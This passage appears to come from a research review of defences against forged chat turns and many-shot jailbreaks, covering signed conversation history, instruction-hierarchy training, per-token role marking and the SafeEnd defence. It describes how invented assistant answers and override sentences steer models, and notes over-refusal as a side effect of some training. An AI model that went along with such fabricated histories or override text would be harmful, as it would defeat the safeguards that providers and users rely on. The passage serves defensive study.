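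Deleting the markers is cruder than encoding them as ordinary text. Deletion damages harmless messages, such as a programmer's question about a chat template, and can join the text on either side into a new marker. Encoding keeps the message intact and prevents quoted turns in a pasted log from becoming real ones.

Encoding the markers as ordinary text clearly weakened forged turns on three of the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested. It can still miss markers that a model's configuration doesn't declare as special, and ordinary tokens that act like reserved ones.

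A bigger limit is that an invented dialogue doesn't need reserved tokens. A user can label the speakers "User" and "Assistant", or imitate the model's style without labels. No token filter can remove such text, because the same words and layout appear in interviews, play scripts and customer-service records. Sanitization therefore stops chat users from controlling turns the way an API caller can, but they can still write a persuasive imitation.

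### History on the server

Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies for client-supplied history. In the first, the server keeps the conversation and the caller sends only the new message. A caller who wants verse could then ask how bees find their way home, but couldn't send the two couplets as earlier answers, because the server's record of the conversation would be empty.

This works only if the server alone can write the assistant's turns. OpenAI's stored conversations don't meet that condition, because callers can add assistant messages to them.

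Russinovich and Salem warn that storing every user's chat history could be expensive. Deleting conversations early saves space, but a person who returns after the deletion has to start again or supply the old messages, which the server can no longer check.

### A signed exchange

Their second proposal, which they consider more scalable, is to sign the history cryptographically. The caller still stores the conversation, and the server stores only a secret key. They don't specify a scheme, but a simple one could use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a text and a key. Changing the text changes the tag, and only someone with the key can compute the right one.

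With the rhyming example, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The caller sends the system message s and asks why the sea has tides (q₁). The model answers in prose (a₁).
2. The server computes t₁ = MAC(k, c ⊕ s ⊕ q₁ ⊕ a₁), where k is the secret key and c is a number for this conversation. It returns a₁, c and t₁.
3. The caller asks why leaves turn yellow (q₂) and sends the earlier messages back with c and t₁. The server recomputes the tag, finds that it matches and passes the messages to the model without the tag.
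4. The model answers in prose again (a₂). The server computes t₂ = MAC(k, t₁ ⊕ q₂ ⊕ a₂) and returns it with the answer.
5. The caller replaces a₁ with the couplet about tides and asks about bees. The recomputed tags no longer match, so the server rejects the request.

The second tag depends on the first, so the caller can't drop the first exchange, swap the order or insert an exchange from another conversation. The server must also record where each piece ends, or the caller could move words from a question into an answer without changing the joined text. If the caller had sent the invented five-message history at the start, the server would have rejected it because it had no tags.

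Google's encrypted thought signatures already perform a related check on reasoning, and Anthropic's retry token performs one on interrupted answers, but neither authenticates an ordinary history of questions and answers.

A valid tag proves only that the model produced an answer in that conversation. The caller could ask the model to repeat the couplet about tides word for word, and the server would sign the result. Because the tag also covers the question, the history would at least show that the caller had dictated the couplet. A harmful answer obtained through another jailbreak would also get a valid tag, and could then make the model more likely to comply with further requests in the same conversation.

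### Edits, imports and open models

Signatures also block legitimate changes. An application that removes old messages to save space would break the chain of tags. The server could allow this by signing each exchange separately, but then a caller could keep only the exchanges that give a misleading impression. Correcting a spelling mistake in an answer would invalidate its tag under either scheme.

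A conversation imported from another provider would also fail verification, because the new provider doesn't have the old one's key. Public-key signatures could solve part of this problem, since anyone can check them without being able to create them. The providers would have to agree on a format, and the new provider would learn only that the old provider's model wrote the answers.

The children's publisher has a simpler problem, which is that its sample answers can't have valid tags. Instead of rejecting them, a provider could accept them under a separate role for examples. The label would then be accurate, but the model would still have to determine how much the examples should influence its output.

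With open-weight models, the user controls the whole input and can remove any check that runs outside the model. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into the model itself, so that it rejects a history with an invalid signature. This probably wouldn't stop a determined user. The model generates its answers on the user's machine, so either the signing key is there too or an outside server has to sign every answer. The user could also retrain the model to ignore the check. Russinovich and Salem propose all these remedies but report no tests of them.

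### Training on an instruction hierarchy

Proof of origin can't help when a user openly writes an invented dialogue in their own message. The model then has to judge how much influence the text should have. One way to teach this is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that determines whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2024.

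Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the roles in the order system, developer, user and tool. They define the rule through a set of permitted answers that shrinks with each role. B₀ contains every possible answer, and Cᵢ contains the answers that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

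Suppose the system message requires answers suitable for small children. If the user asks for a rhyme, the model writes a gentle one, which satisfies both instructions. If the user asks for something gruesome, no answer satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's instruction.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning. Each task has a high-priority instruction that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model writes a conflicting message in a lower-priority role, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. GPT-5-Mini earns a reward if its answer still satisfies the high-priority instruction.

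A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing everything, so some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden. Without them, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

The full training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also helped against forged system messages, which the researchers had kept out of training. In a harder test, 127 paid testers could revise their attacks as often as they liked:

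| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor that checks each answer | 43 | 7.1% |

Persistent attackers still broke the trained model on about one task in nine. Its performance in ordinary use declined modestly. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but its win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its user-preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

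It's less clear how much this training helps against invented assistant answers. The ranking leaves out the assistant role, although OpenAI's harmony format places it between user and tool. Even with a rank for the assistant, the rule would have no conflict to resolve in the two couplets, because they demonstrate a style without giving an instruction. A model could therefore follow the hierarchy perfectly and still start answering in verse.

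If the system message contains a safety policy, continuing a pattern of harmful demonstrations would violate it. When Guo and colleagues added such a policy, the trained model gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model. But the test used difficult conversations of the kind real users have, and the training attacks came from lower-priority roles, so the result doesn't measure resistance to a fabricated history.

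### Role training that learns something else

A model can also do well on such tests without learning to tell roles apart. If attacks always appear in the user's message during training, the model may instead learn to recognize text that looks like an attack. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 they fine-tuned on instruction-hierarchy data.

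The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as ones for personal investment advice. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore these limits, either in the user's message or in the system message. A model that distinguishes the roles should be more willing to comply when the system message lifts the limits. These are the refusal rates:

| Model | Sentence in user message | Sentence in system message |
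|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After hierarchy training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Training made the model less sensitive to who had written the sentence. Refusing isn't clearly wrong in the second case, because the system message now contradicts itself. The test also used only one wording and 50 cases. But the gap almost vanished, when it should have widened if the training had taught the model to distinguish roles.

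In further experiments, mainly on Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues trained models only on harmless examples and tested them on attacks. A typical system message asked the model to classify a question. The user's message was a question, such as what would happen if people lived forever, which the model had to classify without answering. After training, the model resisted many attacks, but its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user texts. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever role they came from.

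Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this. The share of attacks resisted rose from 33% to 96% in a test of extracting the system message, and from 33% to 72% in a test of overriding it. Another shortcut then appeared, in which the model treated text near the start of the sequence as privileged, so putting a few general sentences before the main instruction cut its success in one test from 100% to below 50%. Shifting the position numbers of the main instruction, without adding any text, had a similar effect. This fits the probe results on gpt-oss-20b, where position could outweigh the system tags.

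Wang and colleagues argue that developers who patch such shortcuts one by one will keep finding new ones. They propose a stronger signal, a jump of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system message and the user message. With the original training data, this raised Llama-3-8B's resistance to extraction from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to overriding rose only from 33% to 37%, and its result on one of the other two tests got slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed within two points of standard fine-tuning. The method separates one system message from one user message, and the researchers didn't test it on long chats, where user and assistant turns alternate many times.

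### Marking the role on every token

Role tokens mark only the start and end of a turn, not each word inside it. Some researchers have therefore changed the model's input to label each token with its role. The application supplies these labels separately from the text, so a user can't change them by typing a role token into a message.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE), add a learned vector for the role to the vector for the token:

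input = e(token) + e(role)

Their four roles are system, user, data and the model's own output. One of their tests comes close to a fabricated turn. The attacker controls only the data, and writes an invented response to the user's task followed by a new instruction. These are the shares of such attacks that Llama-2-13B resisted:

| Training data | Position of the attack | Plain-text labels | Reserved tokens | Reserved tokens and ISE |
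|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | End of the data | 5% | 7% | 40% |
| Harmless only | Start and end | 2% | 13% | 34% |
| Attacks included | End of the data | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacks included | Start and end | 86% | 91% | 99.5% |

ISE helped considerably when the model had not been trained on attacks, though most attacks still worked. Training on attacks had a larger effect than marking the tokens. ISE also depended on the reserved tokens, since adding it to plain-text labels left resistance at about 5% in the first row.

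Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark the tokens without learning any new vectors. Their method divides the numbers in a data token's vector into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

Only instruction tokens keep their usual vectors, so the same word enters the network in two clearly different forms, depending on whether the model should obey it or process it. Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way on harmless examples. The models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher at separating instructions from data than they did with ordinary fine-tuning, and general ability changed little in most of them.

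Resistance to attacks improved less evenly. For instructions hidden in ordinary text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set it fell from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. On Llama-2-7B, attacks succeeded slightly more often. The researchers also gave the planted instructions the vectors of instruction tokens while leaving the text unchanged. The model then obeyed them nearly twice as often, which is good evidence that the marking itself has an effect.

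The two studies got different results for ISE. On Llama-2-13B with harmless training data, Wu and colleagues found that it raised average resistance from 51% to 66%. Zverev and colleagues tested ISE on the same base model with a similar set of attacks, and the attack success rate fell only from 45.3% to 44.2%. They used a different version of the training data and added a prompt explaining which text was data, so their comparison model may have been harder to improve on.

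Both methods could correctly mark every word of an embedded dialogue, but they wouldn't expose an invented answer in client-supplied history. The application would mark that answer as the model's own output unless a server had checked its origin. A correct mark also doesn't make a model refuse. Against optimized jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests, models with ISE responded safely only 2–4% of the time, versus 0–2% without it. Wu and colleagues had not trained against such attacks and didn't expect ISE to stop them.

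Both studies trained on single exchanges, and ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data. The closest evidence for many-shot attacks comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, who tried to mark user and assistant text in the activations but didn't reliably improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

### One refused request at the end

In SafeEnd, a defence that Chen and colleagues proposed in May 2026, the application adds a fabricated exchange after the user's request. In this exchange, someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses. The same text works for every model and request, and the defence doesn't change the model or its training.

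These are the success rates of many-shot attacks on two collections of harmful requests, without and with the defence:

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 74.8% → 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 43.5% → 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.1% → 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.2% → 4.0% |

The paper labels these as results with 32 invented exchanges, but elsewhere it gives 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 exchanges and reports that Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% with 32 exchanges to 39.5% with more. The rates without the defence are therefore uncertain, but with it they stayed at about 4% or lower on the open models, even with 256 exchanges.

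On Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. An application therefore has to add the exchange after it receives the complete request.

The reported side effects are small. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds per request, and scores on seven tests of general and long-context ability fell by at most 0.7 points. On one set of harmless questions, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and on another, Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

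Chen and colleagues didn't test SafeEnd against attackers who know about it, and they leave more adaptive adversaries to future work. They did test two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, and report a 0% success rate for both on all four models. Those attacks can adjust to the model's replies, but an attacker who could design a prompt around the fixed text would be a stronger test. Such an attacker might try to make the refusal look like part of a pattern, as may have happened with the invented refusal that Ma and colleagues tried as a defence.

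### Examples that developers need

Developers depend on the same ability that these attacks exploit. Making models distrust all assistant text would be a poor remedy, because the children's publisher could no longer show the model how to rhyme.

The model could instead learn to copy the style of an example without treating it as permission. One way would be to give examples their own low rank in the hierarchy, so that the model follows them only where they are compatible with higher-ranked instructions. Under a safety policy, the model could then pick up rhyming from the examples but would still refuse a harmful request, however many examples showed the assistant complying.

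Tone is a harder case because a comedy app may want an assistant that insults its users, but insults are also a standard test of many-shot jailbreaking. The developer could ask for insults in the system message and use the examples only to show the style. The model would then give little weight to insulting examples without such an instruction. Developers who now rely on examples alone would have to add a sentence to the system message, which is a small burden.

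Existing tests, including those of SafeEnd and of Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model, don't show whether a defence can preserve this use. Researchers could test this directly by sending the publisher's rhyming history to a model with and without each defence and counting how often the next answer rhymes. They would then replace the rhymes with compliant answers to harmful requests, keeping the number of exchanges and their labels the same, and count how often the model complies. A useful defence would barely change the rhyming rate but sharply reduce compliance with harmful requests.
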